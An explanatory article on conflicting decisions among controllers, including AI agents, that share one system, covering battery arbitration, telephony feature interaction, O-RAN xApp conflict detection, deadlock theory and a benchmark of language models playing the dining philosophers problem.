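# Conflicting decisions among AI agents that control the same system

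## Several controllers, one system

Many machines, networks and industrial processes take commands from more than one controller. A controller is anything that decides on commands for a system, such as a thermostat program, an AI agent or a person at a control desk. An agent is an AI controller that chooses its own actions towards a goal. Controllers of the same system conflict when it cannot carry out all their decisions, or when it can but the decisions defeat one another. Arbitration is the procedure that turns the conflicting commands into the one that takes effect. Engineers have dealt with such conflicts for decades, but since about 2023 some of the controllers have been language models. Researchers have placed these models above the existing control software of chemical plants, office buildings and power grids, so far mostly in simulation.

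### The control loop

Almost all automatic control uses a control loop. The 2023 edition of the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security*, from the US standards institute NIST, describes its parts. A sensor measures a physical property and sends the value to the controller. The controller works out a command from that value, and an actuator, such as a valve, a motor or a switch, carries it out. This changes the process, and the loop repeats with a new measurement.

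A command is an instruction that changes the system, such as to open a valve by a further tenth. A setpoint is the value at which a controller is meant to hold a quantity, such as 21 degrees. One very common type, the proportional-integral (PI) controller, subtracts the measurement from the setpoint to get an error e, then issues the command u = Kp·e + Ki·∫e dt, where Kp and Ki are fixed numbers tuned by an engineer. The first term responds to the present error, while the second adds up past errors and keeps growing as long as the error lasts. Two PI controllers with different setpoints for the same quantity, such as 20 and 23 degrees for one room, can therefore never both settle. At least one always has an error, and its sum keeps growing until an actuator reaches its limit.

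Loops can also be nested, with each command from the upper controller becoming a new setpoint for the lower one. According to NIST, the cycle times of such layers can range from milliseconds to minutes.

Two controllers share a system when each can change it with its own commands. They can use different actuators, as when one program runs a room's heating and another controls its windows. Either controller may also have no information about the other, in which case it detects the other's commands only as unexplained changes in the system it measures.

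Conflicts among agents that control the same system are a narrower subject than multi-agent systems in general. *Multi-Agent Coordination across Diverse Applications* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2025) treats people, satellites and even the fingers of a robot hand as agents, and covers road traffic and warehouses. Two trading programs that bid against each other in a market affect one another, as do two self-driving cars that meet at a junction, but they don't control the same machine. Each program manages its own money, and each car steers its own wheels.

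One organisation usually owns all the agents that control a system, which makes common ownership a convenient boundary for the subject. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) covers only agents that one organisation configures and deploys. However, separate organisations can also share control of a system. *From Modular ADMS to Plug-and-Play Ops* (Reiman and Mukherjee, 2026), a report from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, describes a company that decides how much power a group of small generators produces, while the grid operator can disconnect the same generators in an emergency. Disagreements between these two firms also belong to the subject.

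### Why one system has several controllers

The simplest reason to have several controllers is backup. NIST notes that where the failure of a control function would do serious harm, systems often need redundant controls so that operation can continue. Similarly, in electricity networks, a distant control centre can command devices such as protective relays, but most of these devices also have local programming so that they can act when no instruction comes. A backup controller causes no conflict while it issues no commands, but if it misses a few messages from a healthy main controller, it may take over and leave the system with two controllers in charge.

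Separate objectives are a more persistent source of disagreement. *Advanced PID architectures for tracking changing active constraints* (2026) describes a single fan that controls both carbon dioxide and temperature. Carbon dioxide must stay at or below 1,000 parts per million, which calls for a faster fan. The temperature should not fall below 5 degrees, which in very cold weather calls for a slower one. On most days some speed satisfies both limits, but on the coldest days there may be none. The designer knew both limits in advance and so could rank them, giving carbon dioxide priority and letting the temperature fall below 5 degrees when necessary.

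Reiman and Mukherjee raise two objections to having one controller handle all the objectives in electricity distribution. Many of the objectives have no common unit, so somebody has to invent the weights that trade one against another. A single program that computes everything also replaces the separate applications that the utility wanted to be able to buy and combine.

The controllers in one system may come from separate suppliers. Reiman and Mukherjee list five applications that a grid operator and its partners might install side by side. One trims peaks in demand, one keeps voltage near its lower limit, one corrects the power factor (a measure of how usefully the current delivers energy), one preserves stored energy for outages, and one buys electricity cheaply to sell it at a higher price. The last two require the same battery to be in different states. If each application comes from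 a different developer, quite possibly none of them has run alongside the others before installation. *Deconfliction of Centralized and Distributed ADMS and DERMS Applications* (2025), an earlier paper from the same laboratory, describes conflicting commands from several applications to one device as an emerging challenge. Something similar can happen between departments of a single firm. Reid and colleagues observe that business units tend to automate their own areas independently, and that their agents then have to deal with one another.

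The remaining reason, different speeds of reaction, explains why language models have been placed above conventional controllers instead of replacing them. Neubauer, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems*, reviewed 66 studies of language models in heating, ventilation and air conditioning. The agentic systems among them took seconds to minutes per decision, whereas the loops they would have to replace need one within a second or a few seconds. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey of networked control, finds the same arrangement across self-driving vehicles and other physical systems, with the model acting as a planner or supervisor and a conventional controller running the fast loop. A bad setpoint from the model still reaches the machine, but the survey gives a bound on its effect. If the lower controller responds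 smoothly to the parameters the model sets, an error of size δ in those parameters shifts the command by at most L·δ, where L is a constant of the lower controller.

Rosenthal (2026), in *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, tests this division of labour on a simulated distillation column. A language model proposes two purity setpoints every five minutes, and an unchanged lower layer moves the actuators. When the column had to reach new targets away from its normal operating point, the model accumulated at most about 0.36 times the error of a conventional predictive controller in the favourable cases. Its error was roughly ten times the conventional controller's when the task was to hold the column steady against disturbances. The conventional controller also recomputed at the supervisory pace, so slowness alone does not explain the gap. This is one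 author's preprint on one simulated column, and the main figures come from one model, but the result is a reason to keep the old controller rather than replace it.

*OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) describes the fullest recent example of agents placed above existing control software, a simulated chemical plant at Imperial College London. The plant has eight PI loops for normal regulation and 11 independent safety functions that act when a hazardous condition arises. Language-model agents above the loops can change setpoints or start a standby pump, but they may not bypass the safety functions. All three layers have authority over the same equipment, and they can conflict. After a fault, the agents try to keep production going, while the safety functions may halt it.

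Without agents, 18 of 20 fault scenarios ended with the plant stopped. Vyas and Mercangöz tried four models as agents, and with three of them the number fell to between five and eight when each proposed action was checked. The fourth and smallest model had 13 stops with no check, 15 when another language model judged its proposals, and seven when fixed rules were used instead.

Both plants are simulated. Neubauer and colleagues reviewed 66 studies. Four were pilots and none reported sustained operation, although one system issued heating and cooling setpoints in a real office.

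### Two controllers and one battery

Suppose two controllers share a battery that can charge or discharge at up to 100 kW. The cost controller is meant to save money, and because the evening price of electricity is high, it commands the battery to discharge at 100 kW. The reserve controller is meant to keep energy stored for an outage, so it commands the battery to charge at 100 kW. Each repeats its command every 10 seconds, the cost controller at 0, 10 and 20 seconds and the reserve controller at 5, 15 and 25. Neither controller is faulty, and each command is correct for its controller's objective.

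*Agentic Workflows for Resolving Conflict Over Shared Resources* (Poudel, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2026) describes a closely similar case, a simulated distribution grid with two batteries and two applications, one for cost and one for resilience. For one evening hour, the cost application called for both batteries to discharge at full power, a combined 337.5 kW, while the resilience application called for them to charge at full power. Each application had its own language-model agent, which used the application as a tool and negotiated on its behalf.

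With discharge counted as positive and charge as negative, the single battery can behave in these ways:

| Outcome | 0–5 s | 5–10 s | 10–15 s | 15–20 s | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody acts | 0 kW | 0 kW | 0 kW | 0 kW | 0 kW |
| The commands alternate | +100 kW | −100 kW | +100 kW | −100 kW | 0 kW |
| The cost controller wins | +100 kW | +100 kW | +100 kW | +100 kW | +100 kW |
| The reserve controller wins | −100 kW | −100 kW | −100 kW | −100 kW | −100 kW |
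| The commands merge, with equal weight | 0 kW | 0 kW | 0 kW | 0 kW | 0 kW |

If each controller waits for the other to release the battery before sending its command, neither acts. The battery sells no power while the price is high, and the reserve does not increase.

If the commands alternate, the battery reverses every five seconds. In an hour it gives out 50 kWh and takes in 50 kWh. If a tenth of the energy it takes in is lost (an assumed figure), it ends the hour about 5 kWh emptier with nothing gained. The battery also wears, because it goes through 360 small cycles an hour. *Application Deconfliction Characterization and Alternatives Analysis* (Reiman, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) suggests that grid operators give each battery a daily budget of charge and discharge cycles.

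If one controller wins, its objective is met as fully as possible and the other's fails, at a rate of 100 kWh an hour. On a grid with many devices, the losing controller's objective is usually still partly met. In Reiman and Mukherjee's simulation of three applications, when the cost application had sole control, the reserve application achieved 86.5 percent of its own best result and the voltage application achieved 54.7 percent of its own.

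Merging produces a command that neither controller sent. The plain average of +100 and −100 is zero. With three times the weight on cost, the result would be a discharge at 50 kW. In the experiment by Poudel and colleagues, the midpoint between the opening proposals was also zero, which left both batteries idle.

Three rows of the table have the same average. If a meter recorded only hourly totals, its readings would be almost the same for a battery that stood still and one that reversed 720 times, and identical for a deliberate compromise and a standstill.

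If nobody has written a rule for conflicting commands, the system often follows last write wins, in which the latest command replaces the one before. This is the default because a device that keeps its setpoint in a single place in memory overwrites the old value whenever a new one arrives. Reiman and Mukherjee call the result a race condition, in which the system's behaviour depends on whichever application sent a setpoint most recently.

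With the battery, last write wins yields the alternating row only because the two controllers happen to send five seconds apart. If each reserve command follows the cost command by d seconds, the cost command is in force for d seconds out of every 10 and the reserve command for the other 10 − d, so the average power is 20·d − 100 kW. At d = 5 that is zero. Clock drift can change the average even if prices and outages stay the same. If d drifts to 0.1, the reserve command is in force 99% of the time and the average falls to −98 kW. A drift to d = 9.9 raises the average to 98 kW, because the cost command is then in force almost all the time.

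How often each controller sends commands matters just as much. A controller that sends a command only when its decision changes will lose control of the battery within seconds to one that keeps resending its command. A device may also have a different default, such as refusing new commands until it has finished the current one, which favours whichever controller came first, or shutting down after too many reversals. Under last write wins, the conflict can also be hard to notice from either controller's log. If the battery acknowledges every command it receives, the cost controller's log shows only accepted orders to discharge, and the reserve controller's log shows only accepted orders to charge.

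## What counts as a conflict between decisions

Controllers can have different goals without conflicting. If the cost controller decides to sell a fifth of a full battery's energy in the evening, and the reserve controller must keep the battery at least half full overnight, both can succeed. Decisions that the system can carry out together still conflict if any of them fails to achieve its purpose because of the others. A failure with another cause is not a conflict. For example, if the battery is broken and cannot discharge, the cost controller's decision fails whatever the reserve controller does.

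In *Justification Based Reasoning in Dynamic Conflict Resolution*, Damm, Fränzle and colleagues (2019) define conflict by goals instead of decisions. Two agents that know all the facts are in conflict if each could reach its goals with the other's help, but nothing they could do would reach both sets of goals. By this definition, two agents with the same goals are never in conflict, because whatever satisfies one satisfies the other. Their decisions can still conflict when one of them does not know all the facts.

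### Different goals, beliefs or plans

The controllers of the shared battery conflict because their goals differ, but controllers with the same goal can also conflict if their estimates of the system's state differ. For example, two controllers may both be meant to keep a room at 21 degrees, each using its own sensor. If the sensor by the window reads 19 degrees and the one by the copier reads 23, one controller turns on the heating and the other turns on the cooling. Neither sensor has to be faulty, because the two spots differ in temperature, and backup channels can also disagree when each is correct.

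Controllers with the same goal and the same measurements can also conflict if they follow different versions of a plan. Suppose two controllers follow a schedule in which the battery charges until six in the evening and then discharges. At five o'clock the operator moves the discharge to seven, but one controller misses the message. Between six and seven, that controller commands a discharge while the other commands a charge.

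To find the source of a conflict, an engineer can give both controllers the same measurements and see whether their decisions still conflict. If they do, the engineer can then give both the same version of the plan. Any conflict that remains comes from the goals. Each source needs a different remedy. Giving one of the two thermostats priority stops the heating and cooling from working against each other, but the less suitable sensor may end up controlling the room. If the cause is an outdated schedule, the remedy is to update it, which doesn't require deciding whose goal is more important.

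Some commands cause harm only in combination. For example, two electric car chargers might each draw 60 kW through the same transformer, which is rated for 100 kW. If running both blows a fuse, neither car gets its charge, so the decisions conflict. If there is no fuse, both cars charge fully and both controllers reach their goals, but the transformer overheats and wears out early. The decisions then conflict only if the limits of the shared system also count as goals. It makes sense to count them, since the transformer's owner wants it to last.

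Even identical commands can conflict. If two controllers each decide that a valve should open by another tenth and both send that command, the valve opens by two tenths. A command that gives the final position avoids this, because sending it twice has the same effect as sending it once.

### What each agent believes the other can do

Damm and colleagues' definition of conflict between agents with incomplete information depends on what the agents believe. It refers only to actions, goals and beliefs, so it can apply to controllers of one battery even though their example involves two separate cars. In the example, car A is heading for an obstacle in its lane of a two-lane highway, and car B is approaching from behind in the other lane. A's radar indicates that B is fast, but its lidar, which measures distance with a laser, indicates that B is slow. A's goal is to change lanes behind B if B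 is fast and in front of B if B is slow.

A can test for a conflict in four steps:

1. A lists the possible worlds, meaning every state of affairs that fits some consistent part of its evidence. In some of them B is fast and in others B is slow.
2. A looks for the most valuable set of goals that it could reach in all these worlds if B helped, and for the joint plans that would reach them.
3. For each joint plan, A asks whether B might pursue its own goals in a way that makes the plan fail in at least one possible world.
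4. If every plan can fail like this, A believes that it is in a possible conflict with B.

On the highway, A believes there is a conflict because it has no plan that suits both a fast B and a slow B, even though B may not object to anything A wants to do. If B reports that it is fast, and A trusts the report more than its own lidar, A can rule out that B is slow, and the conflict ends without either car giving up a goal. Contradictory sensors do not always cause a conflict. If A only wanted a slow and comfortable drive, it could stay in its lane until B had passed, whatever B's speed.

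A's beliefs about B's abilities matter as much as its beliefs about B's goals. Suppose the cars are driving side by side and A only wants to avoid a collision. A believes B wants this too, so it sees no conflict. If a broken-down car then blocks B's lane and A concludes that B cannot avoid a collision, A has to allow for any action by B. A now believes there is a conflict, although neither car's goals have changed.

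An agent can also fail to see a conflict when its command is about to defeat another. For someone who runs a shared system, the effects of the commands are therefore a more useful test than the agents' beliefs, though beliefs help explain why the agents chose those commands.

Damm and colleagues propose that, to resolve a conflict, the agents first share their observations, then their plans, and then their goals. If the conflict remains, they negotiate over which goals to give up. Each step requires more cooperation and leaves the agents less privacy than the one before, but many conflicts can be resolved before any agent has to reveal or abandon a goal.

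The algorithm for these steps can end without finding a plan, and Damm and colleagues remark that it then cannot settle the conflict without an outside arbiter. Their remark concerns only this algorithm, which they tried on a toy model of the highway, so it does not prove that other procedures would fail. There is still good reason to expect the problem elsewhere, because the negotiation relies on a function that gives a value to each combination of both agents' goals. If the agents disagree about those values, somebody else has to supply them.

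### Feature interaction in telephony

Telephone engineers met the same problem decades earlier and called it feature interaction. In *The feature and service interaction problem in telecommunications systems*, Keck and Kuehn (1998) describe it as a combination of services that behaves differently than one would expect from each service alone.

Suppose a subscriber has both call waiting and call forwarding, and a second call arrives while the line is busy. Call waiting would alert the subscriber to the second call, and call forwarding would send it to another number. Each feature works correctly on its own, but the exchange has to choose between them.

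In another well-known case, the exchange can carry out both features, but one defeats the other. Parents block certain numbers on the home telephone. Their child sets the telephone to forward incoming calls to a blocked number, then dials the home number from the same telephone. The exchange checks the number the child dialled, finds it is allowed, and forwards the call to the blocked number. The exchange could check the final destination instead, but then a parent who has blocked long-distance calls could not have incoming calls forwarded to a distant hotel.

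One remedy was to work out the combinations in advance. *Service Interaction Strategies for the Intelligent Network* (1989), from Bell Labs, suggests comparing a well-understood new service with each existing feature. For example, automatic callback is not available when the busy person has call waiting, unless another caller is already waiting. This gets laborious as features accumulate, because ten features make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950, not counting combinations of three.

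Another remedy was to add an arbiter. *Feature interaction arbitrator*, a patent by Manabe and Yabe (1994), describes a component that identifies and resolves interactions between features such as call waiting and call forwarding. *Feature interaction*, a 2002 review by Calder, Kolberg and colleagues, lists techniques that work while the network is running as one of the field's three main lines of research, alongside formal methods, which use mathematics to check a design, and software engineering.

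Feature interaction is broader than conflict. In *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction*, Zave stresses that some interactions are helpful, although most of the literature assumes that all are bad. She adds that the boundary between good and bad is often subjective. An engineer can observe that one feature changes what another does, but has to know what the subscriber wants before calling this a conflict.

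### Direct, indirect and implicit conflicts

Research on conflicts in mobile networks still uses a classification from the O-RAN Alliance, an industry body that writes specifications for open radio access networks, the part of a mobile network that connects phones to base stations. Operators can install xApps from separate suppliers on one controller platform. The xApps adjust settings such as transmission power in loops of 10 milliseconds to a second. The specifications require training and validation before an xApp that uses a learned model goes into service. Cinemre, Mahmoodi and Farzaneh (2025) point out in *xApp Conflict Mitigation with Scheduler* that this does not prevent conflicts between xApps that each work well alone.

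In a direct conflict, two xApps give incompatible values to the same parameter. Cinemre and colleagues describe one xApp that raises transmission power so that phones at the edge of a cell stay connected, and another that lowers it to reduce interference between cells. Two xApps can also conflict directly over a single phone. In *Conflict Management via E2 Guidance* (2023), a set of slides from O-RAN SC, the software community that develops open code for these networks, one xApp moves a user to a less busy cell and another moves the user back.

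In an indirect conflict, the xApps change different parameters, but sources disagree about what else has to be true:

- Sultana, Adamczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental evaluation of xApp Conflict Mitigation Framework in O-RAN*, require the parameters to influence the same network area.
- Cinemre and colleagues require the xApps to be optimising the same performance measure. Their example is one xApp that changes a cell's offset, which makes the cell more or less attractive to phones, and another that tilts its antenna. Both shift the boundary at which phones change cells.
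- Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz (2026), in *AI-Powered Conflict Management in Open RAN*, require only that one xApp's change affects a measure for which another is responsible. In their example, an xApp tilts the antenna to improve coverage and capacity, and more calls drop, which is the concern of the xApp that handles movement between cells.

In an implicit conflict, decisions interfere with each other through an effect that nobody had mapped. Wadud and colleagues describe an xApp that relieves a crowded cell by pushing phones towards neighbouring cells, while an energy-saving xApp lowers those cells' transmission power. The phones arrive in cells with a weak signal, and more handovers between cells fail.

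The difference in definitions affects how researchers classify real cases. For example, the antenna tilt that causes dropped calls is an indirect conflict under Wadud and colleagues' definition, and also under Sultana and colleagues' if both xApps influence the same cell boundary. Under Cinemre and colleagues' definition, it is implicit because the xApps change different parameters and pursue different measures. In an earlier paper, Wadud (2024) complains that other studies had applied the label "implicit" to what the O-RAN Alliance calls indirect, and argues that this undermines those studies' detection methods. At the least, counts of indirect conflicts from two studies are comparable only if both define the term the same way.

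Implicit conflicts also differ from the other kinds in that the label depends on what engineers know. Once somebody records that low power in neighbouring cells stops load balancing from working, the conflict is no longer implicit, although the network behaves as before.

### Detecting a conflict while the system runs

Direct conflicts are the easiest to detect, because a program can compare commands before the network receives them. Sultana and colleagues tested such a check with two xApps on a radio testbed. Every command passes through a component that looks for other active commands with the same target. To detect indirect conflicts, the component also needs a list of parameters that affect one another.

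Another method waits until performance falls and then looks for the cause. The system that Wadud and colleagues describe works like this:

1. A monitor compares each performance measure with its target and raises an alarm if the measure misses it.
2. The detector looks up the most recent parameter change in a log, along with the xApp that made it.
3. It consults three maps. They list the parameters that affect each measure, the xApps responsible for each measure, and the xApps that control each parameter.
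4. If the xApp that made the change is the only one responsible for the measure, there is no conflict, because it has harmed only its own goal.
5. If the map links the parameter to the measure, the detector checks whether any xApp both controls the parameter and is responsible for the measure. If so, the conflict is direct, and otherwise it is indirect.
6. If the map does not link them, the conflict is implicit when the parameter is on a list of those that belong to no xApp. In all other cases the answer is "no conflict".

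In one simulated run, an energy-saving xApp lowered the transmission power, and throughput fell below its target. After throughput had stayed there for 10 seconds, the delay set for the alarm, the detector reported a direct conflict between this xApp and the one that manages handovers, since both control transmission power.

Step 5 does not quite match the definition of a direct conflict. Suppose only one xApp controls the antenna tilt, but it shares responsibility for dropped calls with a second xApp. If a change of tilt causes more calls to drop, the detector reports a direct conflict because the first xApp appears in both maps, even though no other xApp has changed the tilt. The method can also identify the wrong cause. If a sudden crowd of users slows the network just after an xApp has changed a related parameter, the method attributes the slowdown to that xApp, based on the log and the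 maps.

Wadud and colleagues tested whether machine learning could replace these rules. They generated synthetic records for networks of 5 to 50 xApps, each with a million time steps, and used the rules to label every record as one of the three kinds of conflict or as no conflict. They then trained three models on the labeled records. The first was a graph neural network, which learns from the links between xApps, parameters and measures. The second was the same network trained with extra synthetic examples of the rare kinds of conflict, and the third was a model that processes records as a sequence.

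Fewer than one record in ten contained a conflict, so a program that labelled every record "no conflict" would have been right more than 90% of the time. The plain graph network labelled at least 95.7% of the records correctly in every setting. The macro-averaged F1 is a fairer score because it gives each class equal weight. The plain graph network's F1 fell as low as 66.6%, while the version with extra examples stayed above 99.7%.

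The researchers also simulated part of central Dublin, with 13 cells and 117 phones, for 540 seconds. The plain graph network was right 99.05% of the time and the other two models 100%. The models took about 0.12 milliseconds per case, and the rules took 0.41.

These scores show that the models can imitate the rules, but not that the rules identify conflicts correctly. The rules produced the labels, so a model that copied a mistake in step 5 would be scored as correct. The Dublin data are also easier than the synthetic data because all their conflicts are direct.

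The gain in speed saves only about 0.3 milliseconds after an alarm that takes 10 seconds to go off, and the rules already run well within the 10 milliseconds of the fastest control loop. Wadud and colleagues argue that rules become too slow in large networks, and calculate that a log of a million rows could need 100 million operations. But a live detector has to classify only the newest row, which takes about 100 operations on the same assumptions. Their stronger argument is that engineers would have to keep revising the rules as suppliers add xApps.

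### Conflicts that nobody mapped

The detector can miss an implicit conflict even after it has caused harm. In the example of the crowded cell, the energy-saving xApp controls transmission power, so this parameter is not on the list of parameters without an xApp. By assumption, the map also does not link it to the load on the crowded cell. When that load triggers the alarm, step 6 returns "no conflict" for the same case that Wadud and colleagues use to explain implicit conflicts. In their synthetic data, implicit conflicts came only from parameters that they deliberately left without an xApp, so the high scores do not cover this case.

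Detecting a conflict before it does any harm is harder still. An alarm triggered by a missed target comes too late, and a check on outgoing commands finds only the links that someone has specified. Wadud and colleagues propose models that learn the network's normal behaviour and warn of small deviations before a measure misses its target. This could work for a conflict whose effects build up gradually, but their experiments tested the labelling of conflicts, not early warning. A related study, *Confidence-Aware xApp Conflict Triage in Open RAN* (2026), used a single pair of xApps in direct conflict over transmission power and left other kinds of conflict to future work.

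Programs can also learn missing links from data. *Twin-Fidelity-Aware Resolution of Direct xApp Conflicts in Open RAN* (2026) describes earlier research that used graph learning to discover hidden relations between applications and the resources they influence. But a program can learn a link from records only if its effect has already appeared in them. The effect of a new conflict therefore has to appear first where it can do less harm, such as in a simulation, a test before deployment or a small trial change on the live network.

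Such trials can also miss a conflict. Cinemre and colleagues note that two xApps may conflict under some conditions and coexist under others, and that it is hard to predict which xApps will be active together. For example, an energy saver and a load balancer may cause no trouble on a quiet night but interfere with each other when a crowd leaves a stadium. A trial will also miss a conflict that causes failed handovers if nobody records them.

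## Deadlock, when every controller waits

In a deadlock, every controller waits for another, so none can act. It doesn't end by itself, because each controller will resume only after another waiting controller acts. In a large system, a few controllers can deadlock while the rest carry on. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Müller, 2025) therefore defines a deadlock for a set of processes, each waiting endlessly for resources that others in the set occupy.

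If the shared battery stands at 0 kW, a deadlock is only one possible explanation:

- In a livelock, the controllers stay active but make no progress. Müller's example is a pair of storage machines that reach for the same shelf, both back away to avoid a collision, and then both reach for it again.
- In a crash, a controller has stopped running. Others may wait for it, but it isn't waiting for them, so it is enough to restart that one controller.
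- A deliberate stop follows from a decision, as when a safety function shuts down a chemical plant, and there is normally a procedure for starting again.

An operator can tell these apart by checking whether each controller is running, whether it is still sending commands, and what it is waiting for.

### The four conditions

In 1971, Coffman and colleagues identified four conditions that must all hold for a deadlock over resources. Müller restates them for warehouses, and they apply equally to controllers:

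1. Exclusive use: only one controller at a time can use a resource.
2. Hold and wait: controllers keep the resources they have while they wait for more.
3. No forced release: nobody can take a resource from a controller before it has finished.
4. Circular wait: the controllers form a closed chain in which each holds something that the next one needs.

The standard illustration of deadlock is the dining philosophers problem, which comes from the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra. Five philosophers sit at a round table with five forks, one between each pair of neighbours. A philosopher needs both adjacent forks to eat and puts them down afterwards. If all five pick up their left fork at the same moment, each waits for the fork held by the neighbour on the right, who is also waiting. Two controllers deadlock in the same way when one has reserved a pump and needs a valve, while the other has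 reserved the valve and needs the pump.

Removing any one of the conditions prevents this deadlock:

- Without exclusive use, neighbours can use the same fork at once, so nobody waits. This is impossible with forks and valves, but any number of controllers can read the same sensor.
- Without hold and wait, a philosopher picks up both forks together or neither. Anyone who is waiting then has empty hands and blocks nobody.
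- With forced release, a waiter can take a fork from one philosopher and give it to a neighbour, who eats and returns both forks.
- To rule out a circular wait, number the forks from 1 to 5 and have every philosopher pick up the lower-numbered fork first. Anyone who holds one fork and waits is then waiting for a higher number. In a closed chain, the numbers would have to keep rising and still return to where they started, which is impossible.

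However, no philosopher is guaranteed a meal. If philosophers must pick up both forks or neither, one can go hungry forever because at least one neighbour is always eating. If they instead put down their forks after waiting a minute, all five might keep picking them up and putting them down in step, which is called a livelock.

### Waiting for consent

Controllers can also deadlock when no physical resource is in dispute. Suppose the battery's operator, tired of reversals, adds a rule that neither controller may change the power without the other's consent. Each controller also handles one request at a time, so it doesn't answer the other's request until its own has been answered. At six in the evening, the cost controller asks for consent to discharge at 100 kW, and at the same moment the reserve controller asks for consent to charge at 100 kW. Both then wait for the other to answer first.

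Controllers can deadlock even when their goals don't conflict. If the reserve controller had asked only for a one-minute test that the cost controller would have approved, the two would still be waiting.

The four conditions also apply here if consent counts as a resource. Only the reserve controller can give its own consent, it withholds that consent while it waits, and nobody can give it on the controller's behalf. The same is true of the cost controller, which makes the wait circular. The same remedies apply too. The controllers could answer requests while their own are pending, which removes hold and wait. The operator could require the reserve controller always to answer first, which removes the circular wait. Treating 30 seconds of silence as consent would be a kind of forced release, but both requests would then succeed and the battery would again receive conflicting commands.

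Unlike silence, a refusal ends the other controller's wait. If both controllers refuse, each can make a new proposal. The battery may still stay idle, but only because the operator's rule gives each controller a veto.

A lost message can have the same effect as silence. Suppose the reserve controller sends its consent and then waits to hear that the discharge has finished. If the consent never arrives, both controllers wait even though they agree. Müller uses the term "communication deadlock" for a standstill caused by an interrupted flow of information.

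### Supervisors that block only together

Some controllers issue no commands and only forbid actions. Control engineers analyse them in a framework that Ramadge and Wonham developed in the 1980s. It describes a system as a set of states connected by events, such as "producer 1 takes the drill". The controller, called a supervisor, follows the events and can disable some of them. The designer marks certain states as goals, such as the end of a production cycle. A supervisor is nonblocking if every sequence of events that it permits can continue to a marked state.

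Pham and Seow (2014), in *Multiagent Conflict Resolution for a Specification Network of Discrete-Event Coordinating Agents*, describe a production line on which two nonblocking rules can block each other. Two producers each need equipment A and equipment B to make a workpiece, and can take them in either order. Suppose that one supervisor lets only one producer at a time have A, and another does the same for B. With only the first supervisor in place, a producer that cannot get A waits until the other has finished, and nothing restricts B. With both in place, this can happen:

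1. Producer 1 takes A, which both supervisors allow.
2. Producer 2 takes B, which both supervisors also allow.
3. Producer 1 now needs B, but supervisor B forbids it.
4. Producer 2 now needs A, but supervisor A forbids it.

Neither producer can continue, and neither has reached a marked state.

Ramadge and Wonham's theory calls supervisors that avoid this problem nonconflicting. Let K₁ be the set of complete sequences that one supervisor permits, meaning those that end in a marked state, and K₂ the same for the other. Let pre(K) be the set of all beginnings of the sequences in K. The supervisors are nonconflicting if

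pre(K₁ ∩ K₂) = pre(K₁) ∩ pre(K₂).

In other words, if each supervisor alone allows some way to finish from a given beginning, there must be a way to finish that both allow. The beginning "producer 1 takes A, producer 2 takes B" fails this test. It belongs to the right-hand side because each supervisor alone allows the producers to finish from there, but it does not belong to the left-hand side because there is no way to finish that both allow.

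A supplier cannot run the test without a model of the other supplier's supervisor. The number of combined states also grows quickly, since ten controllers with ten states each can have up to 10 billion. Pham and Seow therefore design a separate module for each rule, then add modules that resolve conflicts between pairs of groups. On this production line, an added module could stop producer 2 from taking B once producer 1 has taken A.

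### Language models as philosophers

*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tests whether language models can avoid deadlock in the dining philosophers problem. Copies of one model play all the philosophers. At each step, a copy sees the state of its two forks and chooses to grab the left one, grab the right one, release what it has, or wait. A philosopher with both forks eats automatically and puts them down. In simultaneous mode, all the copies choose before any of them sees the result, and if two reach for the same fork, the lower-numbered philosopher gets it. In sequential mode, they act in turn.

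An episode lasts at most 30 steps and counts as a deadlock if every fork is taken and no philosopher has two. The default prompt includes a warning about deadlock and instructions for the philosophers to eat as many meals as possible and share them fairly. The copies can exchange messages only if the experiment adds a channel. A random player, included for comparison, picks each legal action with equal probability.

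With five philosophers and no messages, the results were as follows, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| Player | Episodes per mode | Deadlock, simultaneous | Meals per step, simultaneous | Deadlock, sequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 20 | 25.0% (11.2–46.9) | 0.446 | 0.0% (0.0–16.1) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20 | 55.0% (34.2–74.2) | 0.455 | 60.0% (38.7–78.1) |
| Grok 4.1 | 20 | 70.0% (48.1–85.5) | 0.437 | 25.0% (11.2–46.9) |
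| Llama 4 Maverick | 30 | 76.7% (59.1–88.2) | 0.271 | 0.0% (0.0–11.4) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 90.0% (74.4–96.5) | 0.146 | 0.0% (0.0–11.4) |
| Random | 30 | 13.3% (5.3–29.7) | 0.303 | 0.0% (0.0–11.4) |

In simultaneous mode, four of the five models deadlocked more often than chance, with intervals entirely above the random player's. A likely reason is that identical copies in identical positions tend to make the same choice, while random players seldom all reach for the same side. Hasan and BusiReddyGari write that the models do not separate cleanly from chance, but this is true only of GPT-5.2, whose interval overlaps the random player's.

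Deadlock rate alone is a poor measure of how well the philosophers ate. Grok 4.1 deadlocked about five times as often as the random player, but its groups ate 0.437 meals per step, compared with 0.303 for the random player.

Hasan and BusiReddyGari then varied the conditions for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model with the most deadlocks, in simultaneous mode:

| Change | Episodes | Deadlock |
|---|---|---|
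| None | 30 | 90.0% (74.4–96.5) |
| One round of messages before each action | 30 | 86.7% (70.3–94.7) |
| Three rounds of messages | 20 | 0.0% (0.0–16.1) |
| Five rounds of messages | 20 | 5.0% (0.9–23.6) |
| Memory of the last three steps | 20 | 85.0% (64.0–94.8) |
| Prompt with no stated goal | 20 | 100% (83.9–100) |
| Prompt to predict what the neighbours will do | 20 | 5.0% (0.9–23.6) |
| Prompt to wait a turn or two at times | 20 | 0.0% (0.0–16.1) |
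| Prompt with an ordering rule | 20 | 0.0% (0.0–16.1) |
| Ten philosophers instead of five | 30 | 10.0% (3.5–25.6) |

One round of messages probably wasn't enough for the copies to agree on who would go first. With three rounds, they could respond to each other's plans before acting, and they did what they had announced 76.2% of the time. The extra rounds required four to five times as many calls to the model.

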